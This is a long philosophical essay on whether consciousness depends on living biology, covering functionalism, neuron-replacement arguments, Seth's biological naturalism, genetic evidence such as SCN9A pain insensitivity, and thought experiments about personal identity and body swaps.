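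Some people seem to believe something stronger, that two systems could have exactly the same organisation and only the living one would be conscious. This is easily confused with the whirlpool view because a computer would lack experience on both. On the whirlpool view, that is because the computer lacks the right organisation, whereas on the stronger view it could have that organisation and still feel nothing.

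### Putnam and the octopus

Functionalists usually think the brain is like an arch. Their best-known argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 attacked the theory that sensations are brain processes:

1. If pain is one type of brain process, every creature in pain must have that type of process going on in it.
2. Octopuses probably feel pain, and their nervous systems are very unlike ours.
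3. So there is probably no single type of brain process that all creatures in pain share.
4. They do share a state with a certain causal role, one that injury brings about and that makes the animal protect itself.
5. So pain is more likely to be the state with that role than a type of brain process.

Philosophers call this the argument from *multiple realisation*, because different physical states "realise" the same mental state.

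Putnam borrowed his idea of a role from computing. Ma and Kanai (2026) explain in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that he took a creature's mental state to be one entry in a table of rules, like those of an abstract computer, and that only its place in the table mattered. A turnstile has a very small table. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. Being locked is just having that place in the rules, whether the turnstile is made of steel or wood.

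This version of functionalism attributes minds to too many things. Putnam argued in 1988 that if we may freely choose which physical states count as which entries in the table, almost any object follows almost any table. Ma and Kanai repeat another author's example of a voltage recording that can be read as either Beethoven's Fifth or share prices. They answer that a real mechanism must also respond in the right way when somebody interferes with it. We can decide whether to call a voltage "1", but not whether it opens the next gate in the circuit. This seems a good solution, though functionalists now have to decide how much of the inner mechanism counts as part of the role.

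The octopus is also weaker evidence for functionalism than functionalists sometimes want. At most, it shows that pain does not need a human sort of brain, because the octopus is alive and its nerve cells use electrical and chemical signals as ours do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the general point that a mental state could be realisable in several ways without being realisable in every material. Functionalists therefore need a further argument to extend the octopus case to silicon.

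### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers published the best-known version of that argument in 1995. He asks us to suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, in which every part does what the original part did, would have no experience. He then tries to show that this leads to an incredible conclusion.

1. Surgeons could turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did.
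2. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the patient behaves normally and says the usual things.
3. If the finished copy has no experience, experience must have disappeared along the way, either all at once or by degrees.
4. If it went all at once, one neuron made the difference between full experience and none, which is hard to believe.
5. If it went by degrees, some patient along the way has only faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees dull pink where the rest of us see bright red, but he sincerely says that he sees bright red. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. This is hard to believe too.
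6. So the copy would probably be conscious.

A second thought experiment is meant to show that the copy would also have the same experiences as the original. Suppose silicon gave someone blue experiences where neurons gave red ones. Surgeons could then install a silicon circuit beside the matching part of her brain and switch between the two. Her experience would change from red to blue and back, but she would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. He claims this only under our world's laws of nature, so he can still say that zombies are possible in principle.

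Chalmers accepts that experience might fade gradually, but he objects to what Joe would be like if it did. People often misread his argument as saying that if losing one neuron makes no difference, losing all of them can't either. That would be as bad as "proving" that a single grain of sand is a heap by removing grains one at a time. The philosopher Bradford Saad, in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, thinks Seth misreads the argument this way.

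Seth reports several replies, including Ned Block's complaint that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove, since if experience depends on the material, the operation would affect it. Saad answers that it is legitimate to describe a case and show that a theory has an implausible consequence. He adds that Block has told him he no longer makes the complaint.

Another reply is that people often fail to notice large changes in front of them. But as Saad points out, people in the experiments that show this are not attending to what changes, whereas Joe can be staring at the shirts. A better comparison might be Anton's syndrome, in which people who have gone blind after brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers thinks such patients are different because their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

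Chalmers stipulates that each chip does what the neuron it replaced did, so Joe will say that he sees bright red whatever he experiences. His confidence is therefore poor evidence that his experience is intact. Chalmers can still reply that a person so cut off from his own experience would be very strange, which is true but doesn't rule the possibility out.

The most serious reply is that no chip could do what a neuron does. Seth draws here on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. Neurons affect one another through electric fields and precise timing as well as through their connections. Many also use nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so the replacement parts would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. A study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggests that neurons fire some impulses to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals.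 A chip has no such chemicals, so an engineer would have to make it fire as if it did.

If this is right, surgeons could not carry out the first step, and we can learn little about actual silicon from the thought experiment. Chalmers's principle is unaffected, because it applies only to systems that have the same organisation. The reply suggests that the brain is more like a whirlpool, which is an ongoing process, than an arch, which is an arrangement of fixed parts. But it doesn't support the idea that living material matters apart from what it does.

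It is also unclear how many of these details matter to experience. People stay conscious despite fevers, caffeine and the death of many neurons, all of which change their brain activity at a fine scale. A chip that copied a neuron imperfectly might therefore still preserve experience.

### Block's adding machines

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block distinguishes a *role* from its *realiser*. The role is what a system does, described abstractly, and the realiser is whatever does it. Discussing the article on the podcast Mindscape, he gave the example of two adding machines, one that uses electrical relays and switches and another that uses gears and pulleys. They have the same role but different realisers, and the difference doesn't matter for adding. Block asks whether experience, unlike adding, requires a particular kind of realiser.

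Block compares experience to freezing. A computer can carry out all the calculations that describe water turning to ice without anything in it freezing. Reasoning is probably different, because a machine that goes through the steps of reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block says we don't know whether experience is more like freezing or reasoning. A functionalist therefore can't assume that it is like reasoning, but the comparison doesn't show that it is like freezing.

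Block tentatively suggests that experience may need signals that change from chemical to electrical and back, as ours do between and within cells. He does not think the particular substances matter. Our neurons work by moving charged atoms, such as potassium and calcium, and he would accept neurons that used different ones if the mechanism were similar. He mentions comb jellies, jellyfish-like sea animals that he says had a purely electrical nervous system at one stage and never led to anything more complex. That might show that mixed signalling helped complex animals to evolve, but it is hardly evidence about experience. Block calls his suggestion a speculation and says only that a biological requirement is as plausible as the alternative.

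Block's distinction has a weakness that he partly acknowledges, according to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*. Processes below the level of the brain's computations might themselves be computations. The gears in an adding machine also have roles, since each one turns the next. If a chemical signal matters because of what it does to the next cell, a functionalist can count it as part of the functional role and disagree with Block only about what to call it.

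### Seth and the body that keeps itself going

Seth thinks only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His main reason is that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clear division between the program and the machine that runs it. He says life need not be based on carbon and that his view involves no "neo-vitalistic magic", meaning no special life force.

Seth starts from a theory of perception he favours, known as *predictive processing*. It holds that the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals it receives, corrects the guess when the signals don't fit, and that we experience its current best guess. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, such as its blood pressure, and mostly serve to keep the body within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas when we see a chair, we mainly learn where it is.

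Even a single cell has to work to stay alive. Unlike a car factory, which does not build factories, a cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them. Biologists call this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A cell that stopped would soon fall apart, since, as Seth puts it, "there are many more ways of being mush than there are of being alive". He argues that the brain's predictions grew out of this activity and cannot be separated from it. He also suggests that a shapeless feeling of simply being alive may underlie all our other experiences.

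The philosopher Leonard Dung replied to Seth in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that accepted his article. Saad reports that Dung puts the reasoning into a simple form:

1. There is some feature that only living systems can have.
2. That feature is necessary for consciousness.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

Dung objects that Seth describes many candidates for the feature but gives no reason to accept the second premise for any of them. This seems right. Seth shows that our experience is closely involved with keeping a body alive, and it would be surprising if an animal's experience were not. But that doesn't show that only something with a body to maintain could have experience, any more than our need to breathe in order to speak shows that a loudspeaker needs lungs.

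The philosopher Matthias Michel, whom Saad also quotes, adds that sponges, bacteria and yeast maintain themselves too, and that our bodies keep breathing under a general anaesthetic. These examples don't refute Seth, who never said that self-maintenance was enough for experience. It could still be necessary, as oxygen is for fire. But we know that fire needs oxygen because it goes out when we take the oxygen away, and nobody has done the equivalent for self-maintenance and experience. Stopping a person's cells from maintaining themselves would end the experience, but it would also end everything else the brain does.

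The first premise is also doubtful. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. A robot that rebuilt its own parts might have some of them. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks his reliance on prediction is "probably a wrong turn".

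### What an experiment could show

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask what evidence could support a biological view. They sort such views by whether each includes the claim that living systems can process information in ways nothing else can.

Suppose a chip took over a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness and processed information exactly as the tissue did. The patient would answer every question as before and insist that nothing had changed. Someone who thinks living material matters in itself must say that the patient may no longer have any experience. But experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what people report or do, and the chip would change neither. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that no experiment could support the claim that living material matters in itself, though they accept that it might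 be true.

They say we are already approaching such cases, and mention a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual cortex through implanted electrodes. This is not a very good example because only the electrodes were artificial. The cortex was alive, so someone who thinks living tissue is essential has no special reason to doubt the report.

The main argument is sound, but it also raises a difficulty for functionalists. If we can't tell from the patient's reports that her experience has gone, we can't tell from them that it remains either, unless we already assume that the same processing brings the same experience. Most scientists would make that assumption, and it may be sensible, but the chip experiment could not test it.

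The claim that living systems have special ways of processing information is testable, but its supporters have to show both that the processing is unique to living systems and that it matters to consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has yet shown both for the same feature. For example, researchers have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but have not shown that a machine couldn't do the same.

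To show that the living material matters, a biological naturalist would have to predict that people are conscious of something when a certain biological feature is present and not when it is absent, and then test this. Finding a difference between brains and computers is also not enough. Brains vary continuously, whereas digital computers work in steps, and in a chaotic system tiny differences soon grow large. But the weather is chaotic too, and forecasters' computers can still reproduce a hurricane's size, speed and formation.

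Functionalists could keep their view even if such a test succeeded. They hold that anything with the right role would be conscious, and it could turn out that only living things can have that role. So the whirlpool view is compatible with functionalism. Klatzmann and Doerig add that computational functionalism and biological naturalism could both be false, if consciousness depended on something that is neither a computation nor unique to living things.

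### Where to draw the line between materials

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists slightly differently, by whether they think a computer could ever match a conscious animal in behaviour and, broadly, in abilities such as memory. Those of the first "flavour" think it could not, because it lacks something like a metabolism that those abilities require. Those of the second think it could, but would still have no experience.

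He tests the first version of the view on frogs. If frogs are conscious, anyone who holds this version must say that no ordinary computer could ever do what a frog does. Computers are not especially good at getting around in a messy world, but they are improving, and it is hard to see what would stop them from matching a frog.

The second flavour allows for a mechanical frog that catches flies and escapes from herons but feels nothing. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it makes consciousness oddly unimportant to psychology, since two creatures could learn, plan and cooperate equally well and only one be conscious. He also argues that intelligent creatures have plausibly evolved on other planets out of different chemicals, and that it would be arrogant to assume we are among the few with experience. Once we allow that some other materials could support consciousness, he argues,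 anyone who excludes silicon chips has to explain why that difference matters and the others don't.

This is a hard challenge for someone who thinks consciousness depends on carbon or particular proteins. It is less hard for Seth, who can draw the line at life. Creatures that evolved on another planet would be alive, so he can accept them all as candidates for consciousness. Block can draw the line at the mechanism by which cells signal. But neither has a good reason for drawing the line where he does, as Dung complained.

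Schwitzgebel's division does not quite match Klatzmann and Doerig's, because a computer might fail to reproduce a brain's exact processing and still behave like a frog. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Seth, suggest a way to make sense of this in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They ask how detailed a description of a system's organisation must be to settle what the system experiences. The right level of description might be its outward behaviour, its computations, its detailed causal structure, its workings as an organism, or those workings together with its surroundings. The material then matters because it limits what can have the relevant organisation. When they applied this scheme to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending largely on which level they assumed mattered. They don't present this as a real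 estimate, but it shows how much of the disagreement is about the level of detail.

### Neither side needs a soul

Physicalists and dualists can each take either side of this dispute. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, stresses that what consciousness is and which systems have it are separate questions. Block is a physicalist who suspects that biology matters, while many other physicalists are functionalists. Chalmers thinks that experience is non-physical and that a silicon copy of a brain would have it. Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that a dualist could also be a biological naturalist, by holding that the laws of nature attach experience only to living tissue.

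None of these positions requires a soul. A believer could add one to any of them, for instance by supposing that God gives souls only to living bodies, but this would not change the arguments about octopuses, chips and self-maintaining cells. According to functionalists, a child's experience began when her brain became organised in a certain way. Seth's view adds that her brain also had to be alive. Neither explanation need include a self that existed beforehand and was then placed in a body.

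## The comparison of consciousness with a bodily trait

Nobody thinks that a child's brown eyes existed before she did and then went into her face. Her eye colour is a *phenotypic trait*, a characteristic of an organism that results from its genes, its development and its environment. People who think that experience belongs to the living brain often say that it is the same sort of thing. As an argument:

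1. A trait such as eye colour results from an organism's genes, development and environment.
2. If something results from these, nobody put it into the organism, and it makes no sense to ask why it went to this body and not another.
3. Experience results from an organism's genes, development and environment.
4. So nobody put experience into a body, and it makes no sense to ask why it went to this one.

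Premise 1 is uncontroversial. Genes largely determine how much pigment the iris makes, but eye color can still change. Many babies have blue eyes that turn brown during their first year, and some eye drops for glaucoma darken the iris permanently.

Premise 2 is false as it stands, though it looks just as safe. A spider's web results from the spider's genes, its development and the place where it lives. In 1982 the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that such things belong to an animal's "extended phenotype". Yet a web is a separate object from the spider. It makes sense to ask why the web is in this corner of the shed, and it may still hang there after the spider has died.

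So something can have the right causes without being a feature of the body. Nobody had to put the brown into the child's eyes, because brown is a property of the eyes themselves. The argument works only if experience is likewise a property of her body. Swinburne thinks that a law of nature may give each foetus a soul. He could accept that the child's experience has ordinary biological causes and still say that it belongs to something separate from her body, as a web is separate from the spider that made it.

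Premise 3 is the one that biologists can test, and the best evidence comes from genes that change what people experience.

### Genes that change colour vision

We see colours by comparing signals from three kinds of cone, the light-sensitive cells we use in daylight. The genes for two of the pigments, which respond best to long and to medium wavelengths, are next to each other on the X chromosome. Neitz and Neitz (2021), in *Intermixing the OPN1LW and OPN1MW Genes Disrupts the Exonic Splicing Code*, explain that these genes are more than 96% identical. Adjacent genes this similar easily misalign when chromosomes exchange DNA, which can leave a chromosome with one gene missing or a mixture of the two.

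A man who inherits such a chromosome may have only one kind of pigment where most people have two, so he cannot easily tell red from green. This affects about one man in twelve, but only one woman in 230, since a woman has a second X chromosome that usually makes up for a faulty one.

The pattern of cones also depends on development. Each cone uses only one of the two genes, and which one is a matter of chance, so two people with the same genes would have different patterns.

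Inherited colour blindness is good evidence that genes affect what experience is like. But the genes involved act in the eye. They change the signals that reach the brain, as tinted glasses do. A dualist who thinks the soul sees through the eyes would expect colour blindness just as a physicalist does.

### Children who have never felt pain

Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, describe a ten-year-old boy, known to doctors in northern Pakistan, who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house. The team then found six children in three related families who had never felt pain. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues when they were small, and two had lost the end of the tongue. Most had broken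 bones or bone infections that nobody noticed at the time, because the children limped without complaining.

The children could feel touch, warmth, cold, tickling and pressure. They felt it when a doctor squeezed their Achilles tendon or took blood, but did not find it unpleasant. The team examined the nerves of two children most closely and found them normal.

The researchers compared the families' DNA and narrowed the search to a region of about fifty genes. All six children had two broken copies of one of these genes, *SCN9A*, which carries the instructions for a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and helps them fire. Each family had a different mutation in the gene, with the same result. When the researchers put the normal gene into laboratory-grown cells, the sodium current was more than a hundred times as strong as in cells without the channel. With any of the three mutated genes,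 it was no stronger than the background.

Other mutations in the same protein have the opposite effect. They make the channel open too readily, so people have attacks of burning pain after mild warmth or exercise.

*SCN9A* is probably needed for transmitting warnings of injury to the brain, rather than for the experience of pain itself. The channel is most plentiful in the nerves that carry these warnings towards the spinal cord, and Cox and colleagues thought the fault most likely lay there, though they could not rule out one in the brain. *Case Report*, a 2014 paper, supports their view. It describes a 37-year-old woman with the same condition who, after childbirth, developed symptoms that resembled pain from damaged nerves and that she "now readily describes as pain". If she is describing them correctly, her brain had always been able to produce pain but had never received the usual signals.

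Both cases support premise 3 in a limited form, because genes help determine which experiences a person has. Neither shows that genes and development explain why the person has any experience at all.

### What heritability can and cannot measure

Geneticists often describe a trait as more or less *heritable*, and the word is easily misunderstood. Heritability measures how far genetic differences account for the differences between people in some population. It starts from the *variance* of the trait, the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives,

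*V*ₚ = *V*ɢ + *V*ᴇ, and heritability = *V*ɢ / *V*ₚ,

where *V*ₚ is the variance of the trait, *V*ɢ the part due to genes and *V*ᴇ the part due to the environment. The encyclopedia adds that real cases are messier, because genes and environments affect each other.

Researchers often estimate the ratio by comparing twins. Identical twins share roughly all their DNA and fraternal twins about half, so if genes matter a lot, identical twins should be more alike. In the encyclopedia's example, the heights of identical twins have a correlation of 0.95 and those of fraternal twins 0.55. Doubling the difference gives 0.8, so genetic differences account for about 80% of the variance in height in that population. This does not mean that 80% of any one person's height comes from their genes.

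Block (1996), in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, distinguishes heritability from what he calls genetic determination. Our genes cause us to grow five fingers on each hand in any normal environment. Yet the heritability of finger number is very low, because most people with fewer than five lost fingers in an accident or had a problem in the womb. In some places, wearing earrings was once highly heritable because nearly everyone who wore them had two X chromosomes, but no gene makes anybody wear earrings.

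To measure how heritable consciousness is, we could score conscious people 1 and unconscious people 0. In a group of a thousand healthy people who are awake, everyone scores 1. Nobody differs from the mean, so *V*ₚ and *V*ɢ are both zero, and the heritability is 0/0, which is undefined. It would be wrong to call it 100% on the grounds that everyone inherits consciousness, or to call it zero.

If one of the thousand has permanently lost consciousness in a car crash, the variance is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The ratio is now defined, but it is zero because an injury caused the only difference. This doesn't show that genes are irrelevant to consciousness, just as lost fingers don't show that genes are irrelevant to hands.

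How people experience things varies, for example in colour vision and sensitivity to pain, and geneticists can study this variation. So someone who says that consciousness is heritable "like any other trait" may have good evidence about the kind of experience people have but none about why people have experience at all.

Being conscious at all is more like having five fingers. As far as anyone can tell, every child whose brain develops normally becomes conscious, in any normal environment. This makes it very plausible that genes and development are responsible. But Swinburne's law would have the same result, since every normal foetus would get a soul. This regularity is therefore evidence about what causes experience, though it leaves open whether experience is a feature of the body or of something the body gives rise to.

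### Whether experience evolved because it was useful

Evolution might seem to offer better support for the comparison. If natural selection shaped experience as it shaped the eye, experience would look much more like an ordinary part of the animal.

In 1890 the psychologist William James made an argument of this kind against the theory that feelings accompany brain activity without affecting it.

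1. On the whole, things that harm us hurt and things that benefit us feel good.
2. If feelings had no effect on what animals do, natural selection could not have arranged this. Burns might as well have been delightful and breathing agony.
3. If feelings do affect behaviour, selection explains the match, since animals that enjoyed harmful things died out.
4. So feelings probably affect behaviour.

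James remarked that an animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to put its head under water would live for four or five minutes. There are exceptions, such as pleasurable drugs that kill people, but the match between what feels good and what is good for the body is too close to be an accident.

James's opponents can say that selection shaped the brain processes and that laws of nature attach a feeling to each one, but then they have to accept it as a coincidence that the laws attach unpleasant feelings to the processes that make us avoid things. Identity theorists don't have to accept this coincidence, because if the pain is the brain process, selecting one is selecting the other. Neither do people who believe that a soul feels pain and then moves the body. James's argument is therefore good against the view that feelings do nothing, but it gives no reason to think that consciousness is a bodily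 trait rather than something that belongs to a soul.

Dessalles and Zalla (1998), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as Phenotype*, argue more directly that experience is a trait. They compare it to birdsong. Some songs have the acoustic features that best suit their purpose, and biologists can check this by playing artificial songs. Selection favoured the song, and it favoured the bird's brain circuits only because they produce it. Dessalles and Zalla think experience is likewise well designed for telling things apart, because in each sense the stimuli that differ most physically also seem most different to us. They conclude that selection favoured the experience itself.

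The premise is not generally true. Deep red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but violet looks more like red than green does. Even where the ordering holds, an unconscious machine that sorted sounds by pitch would need the same ordering. The argument shows that selection favoured good discrimination, but concluding that *feeling* the differences contributed to it requires a further reason.

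Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, defend the possibility that experience has no biological function. A *spandrel* is the curved space left over between arches that hold up a dome. Painters have decorated these spaces, but builders did not put up the arches to create them. The navel is a biological example, left over from the useful umbilical cord. Experience might similarly be a by-product of complex brains.

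They also suggest that experience might be an accident. On their account, eye colour gives nobody an advantage, and the proportions of blue and brown eyes may have changed because some people happened to have more children. If experience spread in the same way, they say, it might never have reached everyone, and some of the people we meet could lack it. This takes the comparison further than most people who make it would like. It is also the least plausible part of the paper, since we can see that people's eyes differ but have no sign that some healthy people lack experience. If experience comes with any sufficiently complex brain, as they also suggest, nobody with such a brain could lack it.

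A by-product can still have effects. The cortex is pinkish-grey, which affects how it reflects light, but nobody thinks selection favoured the colour. So a person could reject James's opponents and still think experience has no function.

Some evidence points the other way. During certain epileptic seizures, people who seem to have lost consciousness can go on driving or playing the piano, but they don't make new plans or important decisions. That might be because planning needs experience, but Robinson, Maley and Piccinini reply that the seizure might disrupt both. The children with *SCN9A* mutations pose the same problem. Their injuries show how useful pain is, but they lack both the nerve signal and the feeling, so we can't tell which of the two protects the rest of us. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini still allow that consciousness "may well be an adaptation".

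Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, argues that the answer depends partly on what biologists count as one trait. According to several recent theories, experience evolved because *valence*, the goodness or badness of a state, helps an animal choose what to do. In her analogy, a quirk of development makes all feathers blue. Every wing is then blue, but a red wing would fly just as well, so being blue is no part of what wings evolved for. Similarly, valence might always come with experience, yet guide an animal's choices without any contribution from the experience.

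Some biologists count something as a trait only if selection favoured it for what it does. By that standard, conscious experience would not be a trait if it were a by-product, and neither would eye colour if it had spread by chance. Comparing the two therefore requires a looser definition, in which a trait is any characteristic that results from genes, development and environment.

In *How to Live in the Moment*, de Weerd and Dung (2025) think that a better knowledge of prehistory would not settle the matter, at least not on its own. They examine the philosopher Walter Veit's theory that experience became worth having when animals grew much more complex, between about 540 and 520 million years ago. An animal with many possible actions has to weigh food against danger and rest against mating, and Veit thinks that pleasure and pain give it a common scale for doing so. De Weerd and Dung answer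 that this explains at most what pleasure and pain are for, since a computer can rank its options by number without enjoying any of them.

Fossils have a similar limitation. A skull shows how large a brain was, but researchers can use it to work out when experience began only if they already know which sorts of brain produce experience, and they have to learn that from living animals. Once they know it, they can learn more from evolutionary history. If two groups of animals are conscious, their common ancestor was not, and experience does the same job in both, then that job is probably its function. De Weerd and Dung note that most researchers assume experience has some function. This assumption is probably right, mainly because of the match between feelings and benefits that James pointed out, but nobody has yet shown what the function is.

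The argument that compares consciousness with a bodily trait does not depend on whether consciousness is useful. Navels are useless, and still nobody asks how a navel came to be assigned to a particular stomach.

### Where the comparison strains

Anyone can see what colour a child's eyes are, but only she has direct access to her experience. An optician can find out which colours she can tell apart, but not directly what red looks like to her. Mikhalevich calls the general difficulty the "measurement problem". To find out which animals have experience, scientists need reliable signs of it, but to know which signs are reliable, they need to know something about which animals have it. She reports Anil Seth's hope that scientists can improve the concept and the measurements together, as physicists did with temperature. Perhaps they can, but two people who disagreed about the temperature of a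 bath could both feel the water, and they have no such shared access to an animal's experience.

Scientists can also explain how eyes get their colour. Brown irises contain a lot of the pigment melanin, which absorbs light. Blue irises have little melanin in the front layer, and the tissue there scatters more short-wavelength light back out. Someone who knew these facts and enough optics could work out that an eye with so little melanin would look blue. Nobody can yet work out the pain of a burn from facts about the brain in this way.

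The lack of an explanation doesn't by itself show that experience is not a bodily trait. Eye colour was one long before anyone had heard of melanin. But we are certain that eye colour is nothing more than the state of the iris largely because we can explain it. We have no such explanation of experience, so the comparison cannot supply the missing half of premise 2, that experience is a way the body is. It does describe the view clearly for someone who already has other grounds for accepting it, such as the weakness of the arguments for a separate soul.

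### The twin test

Identical twins raise a different difficulty, because the question "why am I this one?" is about a particular subject, and a description of traits may fit both twins.

1. Identical twins grow from a single fertilised egg and have almost exactly the same genes.
2. They are two subjects. When one stubs her toe, the other does not feel it.
3. So having a certain set of genes is not enough to make someone one of them and not the other.
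4. Nor is having a certain set of traits, if we describe only the types. Both may have brown eyes, normal colour vision and a low tolerance for pain.

Suppose one of the twins has lost her memory and reads a complete list of her genes and of every type of trait she has, including her types of experience. If the list fits her sister equally well, she can't tell from it which twin she is.

Real twins are never exactly alike, but differences in their colour vision can't be what makes them two people. Chance gives them different patterns of cones, and sometimes the difference is large. In 1992, Jørgensen and colleagues described identical twin sisters, only one of whom was colour-blind, probably because their cells had switched off different X chromosomes. If both sisters had seen colours normally, there would still have been two of them, and if one twin lost her colour vision at forty, she would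 still be the same person.

A better reply is that the list leaves out the tokens, the particular instances of each trait. The twins have the same type of eye colour, but each has her own instance of it in her own eyes. Likewise, each has her own toothache because each has her own brain. This isn't mysterious, and it doesn't support the idea that a soul must be added to make two people out of one set of genes.

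This reply makes the comparison defensible as an account of experience, because it explains why there are two subjects and why neither feels the other's pain. But it starts from two bodies and assigns experiences to each. The twin in hospital may accept this and still want to know why she is the one with this body. Telling her that experience is a trait, like the colour of her eyes, does not answer her question, because her sister has the same trait.

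## Whether a person could move to another body

Most people can imagine waking up tomorrow in somebody else's body, and audiences easily follow the many films about body swaps. A particular dent moving to another car is much harder to imagine. If the self were a feature of its body, as the dent is of the car, a body swap ought to be just as hard to imagine. So the ease of imagining one may seem to show that the self is a soul that could occupy a different body.

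### The prince and the cobbler

Locke imagined that the soul of a prince, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. He wrote that everyone can see the result would be the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's" actions. But he doubted that anyone would call the result the same *man*, meaning the same living human body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, Locke was arguably the first to invent cases to test people's intuitions about what makes someone the same person.

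In Locke's story, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body, and we conclude that the prince has moved because his memories have moved too. On Locke's view, the soul alone would not turn the cobbler into the prince, just as having Nestor's soul without his memories would not make someone Nestor. The soul matters here only because it carries the memories, and anything else that could carry them would do as well.

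In 1963 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a case in which a brain is moved to another body. Surgeons remove the brains of two patients, Brown and Robinson, and an assistant puts Brown's brain into Robinson's head by mistake. The man who wakes up, whom Shoemaker calls Brownson, looks like Robinson but says that he is Brown, recognises Brown's wife and describes Brown's life in detail. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, assumed that most of us would agree, after thinking about it, that a person goes with his brain in such an operation. If so, Brown has changed bodies although only his brain, about 1.4 kilograms of tissue, was moved, and we can describe the change without mentioning a soul.

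Brown's memories move with his brain, so this case can't show whether Brown *is* the brain or the psychology it supports. To find out, we need a case in which the memories move without the brain.

### One procedure, two stories

In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) imagined a machine that reads the information in two people's brains and writes each person's into the other's. After A and B enter it, whoever comes out in A's body has B's memories and character, and whoever comes out in B's body has A's.

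Before they go in, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. A and B must each say, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money. Suppose A asks for it to go to B's body and B asks for it to go to A's. The experimenter gives the money to the person in A's body and tortures the person in B's body. The person in B's body remembers being A and asking for the opposite, and complains. The person in A's body remembers being B and congratulates himself on his choice. It looks as if A and B have exchanged bodies and A has been unlucky.

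If A entered the machine hoping to get rid of his anxiety, and B hoping to get rid of some terrible memories, both will be disappointed, because the anxiety and the memories will have gone with them. Here too, it seems each man should identify with his memories and character rather than his body.

Williams then tells what appears to be a different story. A man who has me in his power says he will torture me tomorrow, and I am frightened. He adds that he will first make me forget this conversation, then that he will erase all my other memories. Next he says he will give me false memories, and finally that these will fit the life of another living person, because he will copy them from that person's brain. None of this comforts me, because I could go mad and believe I was George IV, and torture would still hurt. Williams writes, "Fear, surely, would still be the proper reaction".

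But this is the same procedure, described to A without mentioning what happens to B. One could object that the omission makes all the difference, because A is going to be in B's body. To test this objection, Williams lists six things that the experimenter might do to A before the torture:

1. He erases A's memories.
2. He erases A's memories and changes his character.
3. He changes A's character and gives him invented memories that fit nobody's life.
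4. He does the same, but the new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. He copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. He copies them from B's brain and also gives B the character and memories that A had.

In case 1, A clearly has reason to fear the torture, and it is hard to see how any of the later changes could remove that reason. Cases 5 and 6 differ only in what happens to B. If A has left his body in case 6, the person now in that body is not A. The person in A's body in case 5 is exactly like the one in case 6, so he can't be A either. Nobody else in case 5 could be A, so A must have stopped existing by then, and there is no obvious point at which he did.

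Perhaps some of these cases are borderline, like a pile of grains that is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. Williams objected that knowing this wouldn't help A. If I know that one of five people, including me, will be hurt, I can hope that it will be someone else. If there is no fact about whether the victim will be me, I have nothing definite to hope for or fear, and I can't expect a pain that is only partly mine. Williams tentatively concluded that A should identify with his own body and choose to have the other one tortured, though he admitted that this would be risky.

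Williams did not think either story supports the existence of a soul. If people were ghosts in bodies, the exchange might be the one procedure that really made the ghosts change places. But he wrote that "we cannot seriously use such a model". The experimenter could equally have stopped at case 5, or gone on to produce two people with A's memories. The exchange is just the outcome we are most inclined to call a change of bodies.

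### How far to trust these intuitions

A cannot both leave his body and stay in it, so at least one of Williams's stories must be misleading. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, adds a third story that makes the intuitions look even less reliable. In it, my captor says I will wake up in a strange body with all my memories, and he will torture me there. I am afraid of that too, so when I imagine the procedure from the inside, I can imagine staying in my body as easily as leaving it.

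Ninan concludes that imagining the case from the inside favours the *simple view*, on which being the same person does not consist in any continuity of body, brain or psychology. Williams had thought that it favoured bodily continuity. The simple view allows for a soul but does not require one. Ninan treats such imagining as some evidence about what is possible, though other considerations could outweigh it.

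Imaginary cases are probably very weak evidence about whether a person could move to another body. In one, a captor says "you" at every step, and the listener imagines being whoever "you" is. If we can follow ourselves through any story told this way, being able to follow one is little evidence that it could happen. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit recommends using imaginary cases to find out what we believe, not what is true.
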